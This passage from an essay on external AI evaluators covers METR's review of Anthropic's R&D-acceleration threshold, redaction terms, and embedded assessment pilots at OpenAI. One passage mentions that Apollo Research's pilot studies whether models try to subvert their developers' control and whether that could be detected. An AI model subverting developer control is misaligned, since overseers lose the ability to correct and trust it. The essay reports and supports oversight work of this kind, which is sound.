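In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to examine that information on the public's behalf.

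Their most striking result concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarised the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier pace, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

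The public report understated the acceleration, at least by leaving out the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not have known this from the published text.

Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It is hard to tell whether the review prompted the declaration, because Anthropic had warned investors three days before the review came out that this might be imminent. But METR had had access to the company's data since August, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review, so it must have seen the findings before they were published. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's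 conclusions matched his own, according to a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. He may have been about to declare the threshold met anyway, or METR's review may have made it embarrassing not to.

The same episode shows how hard it is to tell why an adviser stays quiet. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust had the right to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it. The trustees might have been inattentive, or they might have seen no point in asking for a review when METR was already doing several.

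### What the assessors' terms keep out of view

So far, reviewers with more access have had more of their evidence redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, so there was little to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unreleased models' benchmark scores, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers still had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

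Confidentiality may be less of an obstacle to assessing committees than it sounds. For each of six launches, an assessor could look up the company's plan on the day before the committee met, the committee's advice, and what the company then did. The assessor might then publish that the committee asked for changes to four launches and the company made three of them. This would reveal no trade secrets, and the public would learn more from it than from any charter. The method would miss features that engineers dropped before the company wrote its plan, though interviews could uncover some of those.

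None of the assessments announced so far sets out to learn whether a safety committee's advice affects decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Yet Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that puts six people inside OpenAI for four months, and its four questions are about whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce will study OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one type. These are sensible priorities for a first attempt, but a team could complete all of this work without learning whether the chief executive listens to the Safety Advisory Group.

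If a team did ask, OpenAI's terms would make the answer hard to publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from using what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A researcher's account of how leadership overruled the advisers is the sort of statement that would need attestation. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest, and a refusal on that subject would be useful information.

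According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish anything about such models. This rule hides the cases in which safety advisers would have had the most success, because a model they persuaded OpenAI not to release would stay internal. If the Safety Advisory Group persuaded OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, an assessor under similar terms who found out could not publish results about the model.

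The developer also picks the assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a conflict of interest and proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their judgement of a developer. Transluce has tried to limit the conflict by taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and desks, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access.

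Outsiders could eventually learn something about the SSC from two of Transluce's terms. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so this time its information won't depend on what employees put in a briefing. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, and it has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The six-week pilot was due to start in early December. If OpenAI turns down an important request and the committee gets the refusal reversed, the public could see the company's original decision, the committee's intervention and the result.
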